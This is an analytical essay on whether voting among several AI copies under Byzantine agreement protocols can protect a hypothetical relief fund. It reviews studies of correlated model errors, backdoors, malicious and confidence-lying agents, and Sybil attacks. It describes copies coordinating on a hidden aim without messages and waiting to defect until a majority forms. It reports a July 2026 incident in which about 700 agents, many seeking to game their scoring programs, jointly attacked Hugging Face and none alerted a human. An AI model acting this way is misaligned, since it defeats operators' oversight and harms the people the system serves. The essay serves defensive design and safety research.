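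Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test, whether or not they returned the same output. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong on a multiple-choice question. Matching wrong answers are the bigger problem for a voter that compares answers, because they can form a majority.

In one set of results, covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In another set, covering 349 models and questions that usually had ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Kim and colleagues caution that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models might converge on them for sensible reasons.

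They also simulated a job market in which 20 different models ranked applicants' résumés. Each of 20 employers used one model and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some of the rejected applicants were no doubt unsuitable. But seven different AIs at the relief fund might also all turn away the same family, and their agreement would not show whether they had a good reason.

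In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting couldn't identify which one.

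The vote still beat eleven of the 15 models, and the average model scored only about 75%. It lost to the four strongest, presumably in part because the weaker models' votes counted equally. If the fund's operator can test the AIs on realistic cases beforehand, choosing the best one may work better than letting all of them vote. If not, a vote at least protects against choosing one of the worst.

Some of the errors had little to do with how the models were built. A few of the hardest questions were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, or a court ruling too recent for the training data. Similarly, if the fund's application form has no question about medical costs, seven different AIs will all miss them.

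An operator can also choose models for how well they complement each other. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that if errors are independent, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a weaker model that adds new information can improve the group more than a stronger one that repeats the others. Selecting models by the information they added worked better than selecting the most accurate ones on medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews.

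Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how far more models can help. In their model, each AI's errors depend partly on a common factor, such as the difficulty of the question, and partly on chance. If each AI is wrong with probability ε, then even an unlimited number of AIs, with the best possible rule for combining their answers, is still wrong with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√*r*).

Here *r* measures the strength of the common factor from 0 to 1, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If each AI is wrong 10% of the time, the limit is about 0.2% for *r* = 0.2, 3.5% for *r* = 0.5, and 7.6% for *r* = 0.8.

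### Do different training methods share flaws?

All these experiments used questions with right answers. A model's goal depends heavily on how its developers trained it, so two companies that use similar training methods might give their models the same wrong goal.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines whether alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, fail independently. Suppose developers rely on ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together.

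Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. They found that three techniques, all easy to fit into current training, share almost all their weaknesses. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. The second replaces some or all of the raters with an AI that follows written principles. The third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

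Suppose human raters tend to approve of relief fund payments to applicants who write movingly. If several companies train their models on such ratings, all the models might learn to favor good writers over poor households, even if the companies never exchange data. Buying models from different companies wouldn't help the fund much then.

Other techniques seem to complement each other better. In AI debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which in theory should expose a deceptive model, but the debaters might collude. Representation engineering looks for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. It doesn't depend on two AIs opposing each other, but a deceptive model might learn to fool it. Both techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training but differently in new situations. Dung and Mai thought only one of the seven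 techniques avoided that risk, a proposed "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. They expected it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning rather than experiment, and they call their analysis exploratory. Still, it suggests that the fund should ask how each AI was trained as well as who made it. The fund may have few options, though, because human feedback is a standard part of training for many models, and Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained by debate.

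### What the fund gives up by mixing models

Different models have different weights, so comparing their files bit by bit can't show whether one of them has changed. The operator can still compare each model's file with its own backup, but that can't show whether two models have the same goal.

The operator also has to decide how many copies of each model to run. With seven copies and no signatures, a Byzantine agreement protocol tolerates two faulty ones. A flaw in a model can affect every copy of it, so no model should supply more than two of the seven. The fund therefore needs at least four models, and four are enough only if no flaw affects more than one of them.

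The outputs of differently built systems are also harder to compare. In an earlier trial of the missile-defense task, correct programs sometimes seemed to disagree because they did their calculations in different orders. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student the same function for comparing numbers, one that ignored small differences. But this function made comparisons of angles less precise, which contributed to the mistake with cosines that four students shared.

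The coding agents also had trouble with this function. The specification didn't say whether a program should measure an angle directly or measure the rest of the full turn. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes give different results with the comparison function. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program, so Ron and colleagues counted any differing results as failures, although the specification was ambiguous.

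The word "hardship" is far more open to interpretation than an angle, and the test with OpenAI's model spec showed that different models often interpret the same written principles differently. If one AI disagrees with the others about a payment, the voter can't distinguish an AI that has lost the founders' goal from one that has interpreted their text in another reasonable way.

A vote among different readings can also produce a rule that none of the models follows and the founders never wrote. Suppose one model takes hardship to mean a low income, a second takes it to mean few assets, and a third takes it to mean unpaid bills. With one vote each, the fund will pay anyone who meets two of the three tests.

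Suppose a family has a low income, a valuable house and an unpaid heating bill. The first and third models vote to pay, so the family gets help. A few years later, the operator replaces the first model with a newer one that also looks at assets, and the family loses its payments. The fund now pursues a different goal, even though the founders' text and the goals of the original AIs haven't changed.

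One way to limit this problem is to treat disagreement as a warning instead of settling it by majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system with two separately written programs, where the signals turn red if the programs' results differ. The fund could similarly use two different models, pay when they agree, and send the case to a person when they don't.

Comparing two models' outputs and having a person review disagreements can work better than a majority vote, even when the models share weaknesses. In the example where 1% of inputs each defeat half of all programs, a three-way vote fails on 0.5% of inputs, the same as one program. Two programs fail together on only 0.25%, and the comparison still catches any of those cases in which their wrong outputs differ. A person would have to review at least 0.5% of inputs, the ones that one program gets right and the other gets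 wrong.

Ron and colleagues suggest studying the agents' shared failures to find ambiguous parts of a specification. The fund's founders could similarly run several models on invented applications before the fund opens. Where the models disagree, the founders could decide the case themselves and add the answer to the text.

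## What happens when AI agents try to reach agreement?

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running an important AI system as several modules that vote under a Byzantine agreement protocol, with the usual 3*f* + 1 modules to tolerate *f* faulty ones. Every module gets the same input and proposes an action, and the system acts only if enough of them agree. The modules run separately, so a faulty one can influence the result only through its vote. If the others keep outvoting a module, a supervisor can restart or replace it.

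The proposal assumes that modules fail independently. deVadoss and Artzt say the guarantee fails if a single flaw can affect more than *f* modules at once, and they recommend using modules with different designs, training data and suppliers. They point to the Space Shuttle, where four computers ran the same software and a fifth ran independently written software in case a bug disabled the other four. They acknowledge that modules may consistently agree on bad decisions if most of them share a flawed objective.

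The modules' outputs must also be comparable. A voter can easily compare "brake" with "continue", but not two long explanations. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a short list of actions, or having one module propose an action that the others approve or reject.

In one of their examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag. The fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake, but the others outvote it and the car drives on. That is the right result if the object is a bag, but the car would also drive on if the object were a person and only the fifth module had classified it correctly.

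deVadoss and Artzt did no experiments. Other researchers have tested whether language models can reach agreement at all, starting with very simple decisions.

### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of AI agents play a game. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to agree on any one of these starting numbers. In each round, every agent sends the others a number and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds only if the agents vote to stop while all the honest agents hold the same number, which at least one of them started with.

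The agents ran Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, open-weight models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In 600 games without any faulty agents, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. Groups running the larger model succeeded 67.4% of the time, and those running the smaller one 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

All the agents saw the same numbers, so they could have won all of these games by each running a one-line program that adopts the lowest number from the first round. But nobody gave them a rule like this, so each had to guess what the others would do next.

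Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious also made agreement harder. In games where every agent was honest, Qwen3-14B succeeded 75.4% of the time when the prompt said that everyone was honest. When the prompt said that malicious agents might be present, it succeeded 59.1% of the time and took about twice as long to agree.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the success rate. The groups rarely settled on a bad number. Most failures came from running out of time, which agreement theory calls a loss of liveness.

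The malicious agents were weaker than the theory allows, because each had to send the same message to everyone. However, the rules of the game may have made it easier for them to block a decision. According to one line of the prompt, honest agents could win only if all agents proposed the same number, although the scoring counted only the honest ones. An honest agent that took this line literally would keep waiting for the malicious agents to agree. The malicious agents' votes also counted towards stopping the game, so with four malicious agents among twelve, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop.

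A stall like this over an edit to the goal file might do little harm, but if the relief fund's copies stalled over every payment, the fund would stop helping anyone.

### Should the model run the protocol?

AI copies can follow a voting protocol in two ways. In a code-run protocol, the model supplies an answer, and an ordinary program sends the messages, counts the votes and checks for a quorum. In a model-run protocol, the model reads the messages itself and decides what to send and when to stop.

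Models ran most of Berdoz and colleagues' game. The theorems on Byzantine agreement assume that every honest copy follows fixed rules exactly, so they don't cover groups of models like this one. A model that has only been told to help the group agree may act differently each time, even if it is trying to cooperate.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested what happens when a program does part of the work. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, had to agree on a number from 0 to 50, while malicious agents tried to prevent agreement by proposing very high or very low numbers. In theory, the honest agents can reach agreement with up to seven malicious ones present. But they agreed in seven of ten games with no malicious agents, one of ten with two, and three of ten with four. With six malicious agents, they never agreed, whether they had 10,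 20 or 30 rounds.

Anand and Pappas then added a filter written in ordinary code. Before each agent saw the proposals, the filter removed the highest and lowest ones, as many from each end as there were malicious agents. The honest agents then agreed in all ten games with two malicious agents and in all ten with four.

Even when all the agents were honest, filtering out the six highest and six lowest numbers raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, probably because the agents then saw only the few numbers in the middle.

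This attack suited the filter well, because the malicious agents didn't know about the filter and proposed the extreme numbers it removes. Anand and Pappas warn that a more sophisticated attacker could propose numbers within the honest agents' range. The filter alone also doesn't guarantee agreement, because the model still chose each agent's next number.

An AI that is bad at carrying out a protocol by judgment may still be good at designing one. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI agent designed and programmed a new protocol for keeping copies of a database consistent, and produced a machine-checked proof of the protocol's safety. This took about 24 hours and cost about $200. The system also found four previously unreported safety flaws in existing protocols.

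The proof doesn't cover liveness, and Burgelin and colleagues say the work still needs human experts. But the relief fund's operator could use AI in a similar way, by having it help write and check the vote-counting program, then running that program unchanged.

### Do stronger models agree more easily?

Qwen3-14B succeeded about four times as often as Qwen3-8B, so current models would probably do much better at the number game. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested six newer models, three from the GPT-5.6 family (Luna, Terra and Sol) and three from the Claude 5.5 family (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). No agent was malicious, and Gao didn't ask the agents to agree.

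The agents had to decide how many workers a business needed in each of three roles. In the simpler version, four agents each knew one private fact that affected the answer. The harder version had six agents, and some of their facts overlapped or conflicted. For example, two facts described the same contract in different units, and another was that a contract had been canceled. After ten rounds of messages, a program took the median of the agents' estimates for each role.

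Gao counted the agents as agreeing if their estimates for every role were within one worker of each other, and the median as right if it was within one worker of the correct answer. Each row covers 240 runs:

| Task and messages | Median was right | Agents agreed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, with explanations | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| Simple facts, numbers only | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Conflicting facts, with explanations | 68% | 42% | 38% |
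| Conflicting facts, numbers only | 1% | 16% | 0.4% |

Most of these models had little trouble with the simple task if they could explain their estimates. On the harder task, Claude Sonnet agreed on the right answer in all 40 runs with explanations, and Claude Opus did so in 38. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a perfect record on the simple task, did so in only two to five runs each. Gao ran all the models at low reasoning effort, so they might do better at higher effort.

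The program that took the median made up for some of the disagreement. In 30% of the harder runs with explanations, the median was right even though the agents still disagreed. A rule applied by code can therefore produce a good decision without waiting for every agent to agree.

The relief fund could face the same problem if each copy has read different letters. One copy may know that a family has a medical bill, and another that an insurer has already paid it. If the copies exchange only their proposed payments, they will probably not connect the two facts. Explaining their proposals could help, but it would also give a faulty copy a chance to mislead the others.

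### One deceptive agent among seven

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a system called a mixture of agents. Three models answer a question, and three more read those answers and write improved ones. A final model, the aggregator, then reads the improved answers and writes the response without taking a vote.

With Llama 3.1-70B as the aggregator, a judge model preferred the system's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model 49.2% of the time, after adjusting for length. When Wolf and colleagues told one of the seven agents to argue for the opposite conclusion and invent evidence if necessary, the rate fell to 37.9%, eliminating the benefit of using several models.

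The damage was worse when the aggregator depended on the other agents for information. In a reading test, the aggregator, Mixtral-8x22B, had to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage it couldn't see. It was right 37.9% of the time on its own and 92.8% of the time with help from six agents, who had each seen part of the passage and argued for the correct answer without naming it. When one of the six argued for a wrong answer instead, accuracy fell to 44.3%.

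A Byzantine agreement protocol limits each copy to one vote, but in a mixture of agents, a single persuasive argument can change the aggregator's whole answer. Wolf and colleagues found that larger aggregators resisted deception better, but it still lowered their performance. They also tested several defenses, which recovered most of the lost performance.

### Can a group survive six malicious agents out of seven?

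Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report much better results in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. In their experiments, groups of seven language model agents often answered correctly even when six were "malicious", far beyond the limit of one third. In their method, each agent adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

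But the "malicious" agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, with ordinary instructions to be helpful, and they weren't trying to cause harm. For each task, Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions that stronger models tended to get right and weaker ones tended to get wrong. Even so, in one preliminary test on mathematics problems, 63% of the seven agents' first answers were correct. Even if the one strong agent was always right, the six weaker ones must have been right more than half the time.

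In another version, the weaker model got all ten questions wrong and the stronger one got them all right. A classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers estimated each agent's confidence from the model's internal activity. When all the agents could communicate, all seven ended up with the right answer, so all six malicious agents had changed their answers, which a real traitor would have no reason to do.

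These results don't contradict the theorem that agreement requires fewer than a third of the copies to be faulty. The theorem matters only when at least two agents are honest, because a single honest agent has no other honest agent to disagree with. With six faulty agents out of seven, only one is honest.

It also applies to any starting values, including ones nobody can check. On a mathematics problem, each honest agent can work out the answer for itself. If they all get it right, they agree without exchanging any messages, however many traitors there are. The relief fund's copies can each calculate how much money is left. But they can't calculate whether the founders would have helped a family with a valuable house, so honest copies may start with different answers and have to rely on what the others tell them.

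Finally, the theorem assumes the worst possible adversary. Someone who controls a third of the copies can defeat any protocol in at least some situations, but not every group with that many faulty copies will fail. Zheng and colleagues' weaker models were not this kind of adversary.

### What if a malicious agent lies about its confidence?

An agent can try to win a confidence-weighted vote by claiming to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on Zheng and colleagues' method in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol answered a set of contest mathematics problems alongside three malicious agents, which gave a weaker model's wrong answers with a stated confidence of 100%. The honest agents had solved every problem on their own, but after they used the method to exchange answers, most of them were right on only 10% of the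 problems.

deVadoss and Artzt suggest weighting votes by each module's stated uncertainty as a direction for research. This experiment shows that doing so can give a dishonest module more influence than an honest one.

In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent scores its neighbors' answers, discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring ones that it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. *F* is the largest number of faulty neighbors an agent should be able to handle. On the same problems, most of the honest agents were right 93.3% of the time after six rounds.

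That is far better than 10%, but worse than the 100% they achieved before talking to anyone. Communication can help when agents have different information or abilities, but when every honest agent can already solve the problem, it mainly gives malicious agents a chance to interfere. Seven agents running six rounds of this method also need 91 model calls instead of seven.

The method also works when each agent can communicate with only some of the others, provided the network meets a condition called robustness. For *F* = 3, this means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with four or more neighbors outside its own group. If that agent discards three neighbors' answers, it still hears from someone outside, so the filter can't cut both groups off. In the experiments, the shape of the network made little difference to Lee and colleagues' method.

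The method depends on the agents' ability to recognize a good answer. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and stay wrong. When copies must decide what counts as hardship, one that has drifted from the founders' goal will judge the others' answers by its new goal and may reject those that follow the original.

They also tested only one kind of attack, in which the malicious agents repeated wrong answers from a weaker model. A malicious agent as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could write a more convincing wrong solution, or send different solutions to different agents. None of the experiments described here tested a current leading model against such an adversary, so they don't show how well these models would resist one.

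### Scoring answers instead of counting votes

Another option is to separate the agents that write answers from those that judge them. Jo and Park (2025) describe such a system, DecentLLMs, in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. Worker agents write answers, and evaluator agents score each one from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. A program combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from the evaluators' scores. A few extreme scores shift this median much less than they would shift an average.

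Jo and Park designed DecentLLMs to avoid a weakness of protocols in which one agent proposes an answer and the others vote on it. In those protocols, a mediocre proposal can win enough votes to pass even if another agent has a better answer. On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Simulated voting protocols got 50 right when a majority had to approve a proposal and 64 when two thirds had to.

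Jo and Park tested how many faulty evaluators the system could tolerate on one question. They started with eight honest evaluators and added faulty ones that gave full marks to a malicious worker and zero to everyone else. The system still chose a correct answer with six faulty evaluators out of fourteen, but with seven out of fifteen it chose the malicious worker's answer, even though most evaluators were still honest. A minority of evaluators can't move a geometric median arbitrarily far, but they can move it enough to change which answer ranks first, especially when honest evaluators disagree.

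The honest evaluators, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, did disagree, giving one wrong answer total scores ranging from 17 to 94 out of 100. Another wrong answer received a combined score of 83, while a correct one received 56. The malicious worker's answers were also easy to spot, because Jo and Park created them by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. A well-written wrong answer might have needed fewer corrupt evaluators to win.

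### Who decides whether two texts mean the same thing?

When copies vote on written text, something has to decide which texts count as the same answer. Suppose three of the fund's copies write:

- "Pay the family $400 now."
- "Pay the family $400 once they send the heating bill."
- "Pay the heating bill, up to $400, once they send it."

A judge might decide that the first two of three answers mean the same thing, and that the last two do too, but that the first and third don't. Whether all three count as one answer then depends on which texts the judge compares. A strict judge will find no majority, while a lenient one may create a majority for a decision that most copies didn't make.

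The theorems on Byzantine agreement assume that honest copies can tell whether two votes match. If each copy judges this for itself, honest copies may receive the same seven texts and still count different totals. If one judge serves all the copies, they get the same total, but a faulty copy may only have to fool the judge rather than persuade the other copies. And if the judge runs the same model as the copies, a letter that misleads them may mislead the judge too.

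Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tested automatic filters that compare texts. Their agents gave a verdict on a claim and explained their reasons. The malicious agents gave the same verdict as the honest ones but corrupted the reasoning. The researchers set each filter to wrongly reject 5% of honest answers and measured how many corrupted ones it caught.

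A neural network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers caught at most 8% of the corrupted explanations. They didn't stand out because the honest agents explained the same verdict in such varied ways. A simple rule based on wording caught between 38% and 80%. It also always gave the same result for the same text, whereas a neural network's output can vary slightly between machines.

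Xu and colleagues found another weakness in their own protocol. Suppose eight honest agents vote five to three that the evidence is insufficient, and two malicious agents join the minority, making the vote five to five. The protocol's published tie-breaking rule then picks the minority's verdict, and the protocol certifies it as agreed. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote. The quorum rule for Byzantine agreement would also have prevented this attack, because it requires at least seven matching votes when two of ten agents are faulty.

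A program can compare the probabilities that models give a text instead of judging the text itself. Kalai's *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes using the probability distributions of several models to detect harms that people can't find by examining the output. For the fund, a program could calculate how likely each model would be to write a letter that another model had written. If a tampered model had hidden an instruction in the letter, the other models might give that wording a very low probability. The program would need access to the models' real probabilities, because a faulty copy could misreport its own.

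A stricter output format also helps. When Xu and colleagues used one, the variation among honest answers fell about twentyfold and the corrupted ones became easier to distinguish. The relief fund could have each copy fill in a form with the recipient, the amount, any conditions, and a reason from a fixed list. An ordinary program could then compare the forms exactly. But the founders would have to choose the reasons in advance, and a family with an unusual hardship might not fit any of them.

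## How does voting fail when faulty copies choose when to fail?

A Byzantine agreement protocol lets the relief fund's seven copies tolerate two liars, but the operator still has to judge whether there will be more than two. If errors are random, the operator can calculate how often more than two copies will fail at once. That calculation is no longer valid if a faulty copy can choose when to fail, because it can wait until enough others will fail with it.

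### What an error rate leaves out

Suppose each of the seven copies votes wrongly 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about one in three million decisions. But if the copies coordinate their wrong votes, the majority can be wrong up to 1.75% of the time. The seven copies cast an average of seven wrong votes per 100 decisions, and four wrong votes are enough to make a decision wrong. At that rate, the majority is wrong about 50,000 times as often as it would be with independent errors, and more often than a single copy, even though each copy's error rate is still 1%.

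Random errors also give an operator many chances to notice a problem. In the independent case, one to three copies vote wrongly and lose about 200,000 times for every time the majority is wrong. Copies that choose when to fail may give no such warning, because a copy that votes alone to divert money loses the vote and probably gets replaced. It does better by voting correctly until enough other copies will join it to form a majority.

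Checksums have a similar weakness. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and a 32-bit checksum misses only about one in four billion random corruptions. But an intruder who can change both the file and its checksum can calculate a new checksum that matches the altered file. Digital signatures prevent this as long as the intruder doesn't have the secret key. Protecting a system against an opponent (security engineering) is usually much harder than protecting it against accidents (safety engineering).

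Still, engineers build reliable systems from faulty parts, and often use one computer to watch another. Large data centers keep running while their disks fail, and many processors have a watchdog, a separate circuit that restarts them if they stop responding. Checking a plan is often easier than making one. If one AI proposes a harmful payment 1% of the time and a second AI misses 1% of those, a harmful payment should get through only once in 10,000 proposals.

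That multiplication is fine if the harmful proposals are accidents. If the first AI makes them deliberately, it can look for ones that the second AI will miss, and most may then get through. This is easier when the checker has the same weights, because the first AI can test each proposal on itself. The engineers' argument works best for a checker with a simple, narrow job. A short program that never pays out more than $5,000 a day gives a dishonest copy very little to exploit, but no such program can check whether a payment relieves hardship.

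### From no faulty copies to seven

If all seven copies share a weakness, all seven can start failing at once, and an attacker can choose when. Someone who finds a sentence that makes the fund's AI approve false applications can save it for a letter sent just after the fund receives its largest donation of the year.

A backdoor works in a similar way. It is a hidden behavior that someone trains into a model to appear only in response to a trigger. If an attacker plants one before the operator copies the weights, every copy has it. Kalai points out that if the operator used different models, the attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several of them. But he and his co-authors also note that some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work on many models regardless of how their developers trained them.

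### Coordination without communication

The operator could cut the connections between the copies to stop a faulty one from recruiting the others, but copies with the same hidden aim may not need to communicate. Suppose training has left the AI with a desire to move the fund's money elsewhere. Each copy can work out that it needs three others, and that the others have the same weights and are probably reasoning the same way. They could all settle on an obvious signal, such as the first transfer of more than a million dollars, without sending any message the operator could intercept.

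This would not always work, because the copies have different contexts and their outputs are partly random. If each copy independently acts on the signal 30% of the time, a majority does so only 12.6% of the time. But if each copy usually acts on a hidden aim, voting makes that aim more likely to succeed, as with the habit of favoring persistent applicants.

### A good record on small votes

Suppose a copy votes correctly on 10,000 routine payments. The operator can then be 95% confident that the copy's error rate on similar routine payments is below about 0.03%. That bound doesn't apply to a vote on moving the fund's entire savings, because such a vote is not routine.

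A faithful copy would have voted correctly on the small payments, but so would a copy waiting to vote wrongly on a large one, so the voting record doesn't help tell them apart. If the operator initially saw a 5% chance of such a hidden aim, 10,000 correct votes are no reason to lower that estimate. They do make it less likely that the copy is careless.

Giving more weight to copies with good records could make things worse, because a faulty copy that waits to fail would gain influence along with the faithful ones. The operator could stage some large transfers as tests, but the tests would reveal a hidden aim only if the copies couldn't tell them from real transfers.

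### Making more votes

An attacker who can't persuade enough copies may be able to add new voters. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied networks of computers that share work without knowing each other. Such networks often give the same job to several computers in case one is faulty or hostile. This safeguard fails if one computer can pose as several, which Douceur called a Sybil attack.

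One defense is to make every supposed participant solve a hard puzzle within the same short period. But Douceur proved that someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, one computer can pass as any number, because it can take them one after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones also fails, because if each new member needs three vouchers, three faulty members can admit as many false ones as they like.

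If each faulty computer can pose as *g* participants, a system that tolerates faults in up to a fraction φ of its participants tolerates faults in only a fraction φ/*g* of its computers. For example, a limit of one third falls to one fifteenth if each faulty computer can pose as five participants.

AI copies are especially easy to multiply, because anyone with the weights and a rented server can start another one. A single running copy can also vote under many names. Suppose the fund has five honest copies and two faulty ones, and anyone can register a new voter. Adding four false voters gives the faulty side six of eleven votes, a majority. Adding nine instead gives it eleven of sixteen, more than two thirds.

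### Attacking the count

Having every copy count the votes protects the fund against an intruder who takes over a single voter, but the copies still need a list of who may vote. An attacker can exploit that list without adding anyone to it if the system automatically removes copies that stop responding and recalculates the quorum for those that remain. Suppose two of seven copies are faulty, which is within the protocol's limit. If an attacker then knocks three honest copies off the network, two of the remaining four are faulty, and four copies can tolerate only one. The operator can prevent this by keeping the quorum at five, but then the fund can't make decisions until at least some of the missing copies return.

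### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

A recent incident gives some idea of how independently copies of an AI behave. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI confirmed that number, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

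About 95% of the agents involved ran the same internal model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had an exercise that was impossible to solve as instructed and were looking for another way to get a passing score.

The 700 attackers were 58% of the 1,200 agents that communicated. If these agents had been voting, the attackers could have won a simple majority. They could not have reached a two-thirds quorum on their own, but they could have stopped the other agents from reaching one. Seven agents picked at random from the 1,200 would include at least four attackers about 68% of the time. They would include no more than two, the most that seven copies can tolerate without signatures, about 11% of the time.

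But the 1,200 include agents that were communicating at other times. METR also looked at the 533 agents that had already been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined, enough to reach even a two-thirds quorum.

The attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents that OpenAI launched. However, most of the others apparently never found the communication channel, so they don't show what an agent would do given the chance to join. None of these figures gives the probability that a randomly chosen copy would turn against its operator. The 90% figure is the most relevant to copies that face the same situation and can see what the others are doing.

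METR used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access to shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Still, they suggest that the agents focused mainly on the program that would judge their work, which in a voting system is the voter.

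The agents also influenced each other. One recognized that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If copies can see each other's votes, early votes may sway later ones in the same way.

Few agents resisted. METR describes one that refused to take part and another that limited what it did, both for ethical reasons. One agent asked the others whether it should email a stranger for access to data, and dropped the idea when one objected. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did, though nobody had asked the agents to watch one another. A vote can reveal a problem only if some copies disagree openly.

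The agents worked together well. They often understood very short messages immediately, possibly because they ran the same or similar models on similar tasks. At least 19 of them set up digital signatures to prove who wrote a message. Signatures help honest copies agree, but faulty copies can use them too.

The incident shows that agents running the same model can be far from independent, even when their operator intends to keep them apart. It doesn't show how well voting or an agreement protocol would have worked, because the agents weren't using either. It also doesn't show that copies can coordinate without communicating, because these agents could talk to each other.

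METR had far too much material for people to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it was being deceptive. The fund's operator would face the same problem if it used one copy to judge the others.

### Restarting copies on a schedule

An operator who can't tell which copies are faulty can still restart all of them regularly. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes such a system for ordinary computers. It restores each machine on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a fault, because a faulty machine may appear to work properly. It staggers the restarts so that the service keeps running.

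The usual limit of fewer than one third faulty machines then applies only within a period that Castro and Liskov call the window of vulnerability, so the system can survive any number of faults over its lifetime if they are spread out enough. In their tests, a window of between 2 and 10 minutes had little effect on the speed of the service.

Suppose an intruder can take over one of the fund's copies every three days. Without restarts, the intruder controls three copies on the ninth day, which exceeds the fund's limit of two. If the operator restores every copy each day, the intruder never controls more than one at a time.

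Shorter windows also help against random faults. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming faulty in a month and the operator restores them all monthly, three or more of the seven will be faulty in the same month about once every 2,500 years. With daily restoration, three or more will be faulty on the same day about once every two million years. But neither schedule helps against a letter that misleads all seven copies at once.

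Castro and Liskov give each machine a timer that hands control to a recovery program in read-only memory, so that an intruder can't block the restart. A separate chip holds the machine's secret key, and the machines regularly replace the keys they use for messages, so that an intruder can't keep impersonating a machine after it recovers. These protections assume that the intruder can't physically reach the machines.

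Restarting an AI copy clears its context, but the new copy needs records of past cases to do its job, and those may contain the same misleading letter. Notes from the old copy could also pass on its aims. In the July incident, some agents handed their notes to others as their time ran out. If the hidden aim is in the weights, each restart loads it again.

### Controlling who can vote

Because of the Sybil attack, Douceur concludes that a large open network needs a trusted authority to certify its members. The relief fund is small enough to have a fixed list of seven keys, each held by a chip in a different machine. With this list, starting an eighth copy would not add a vote.

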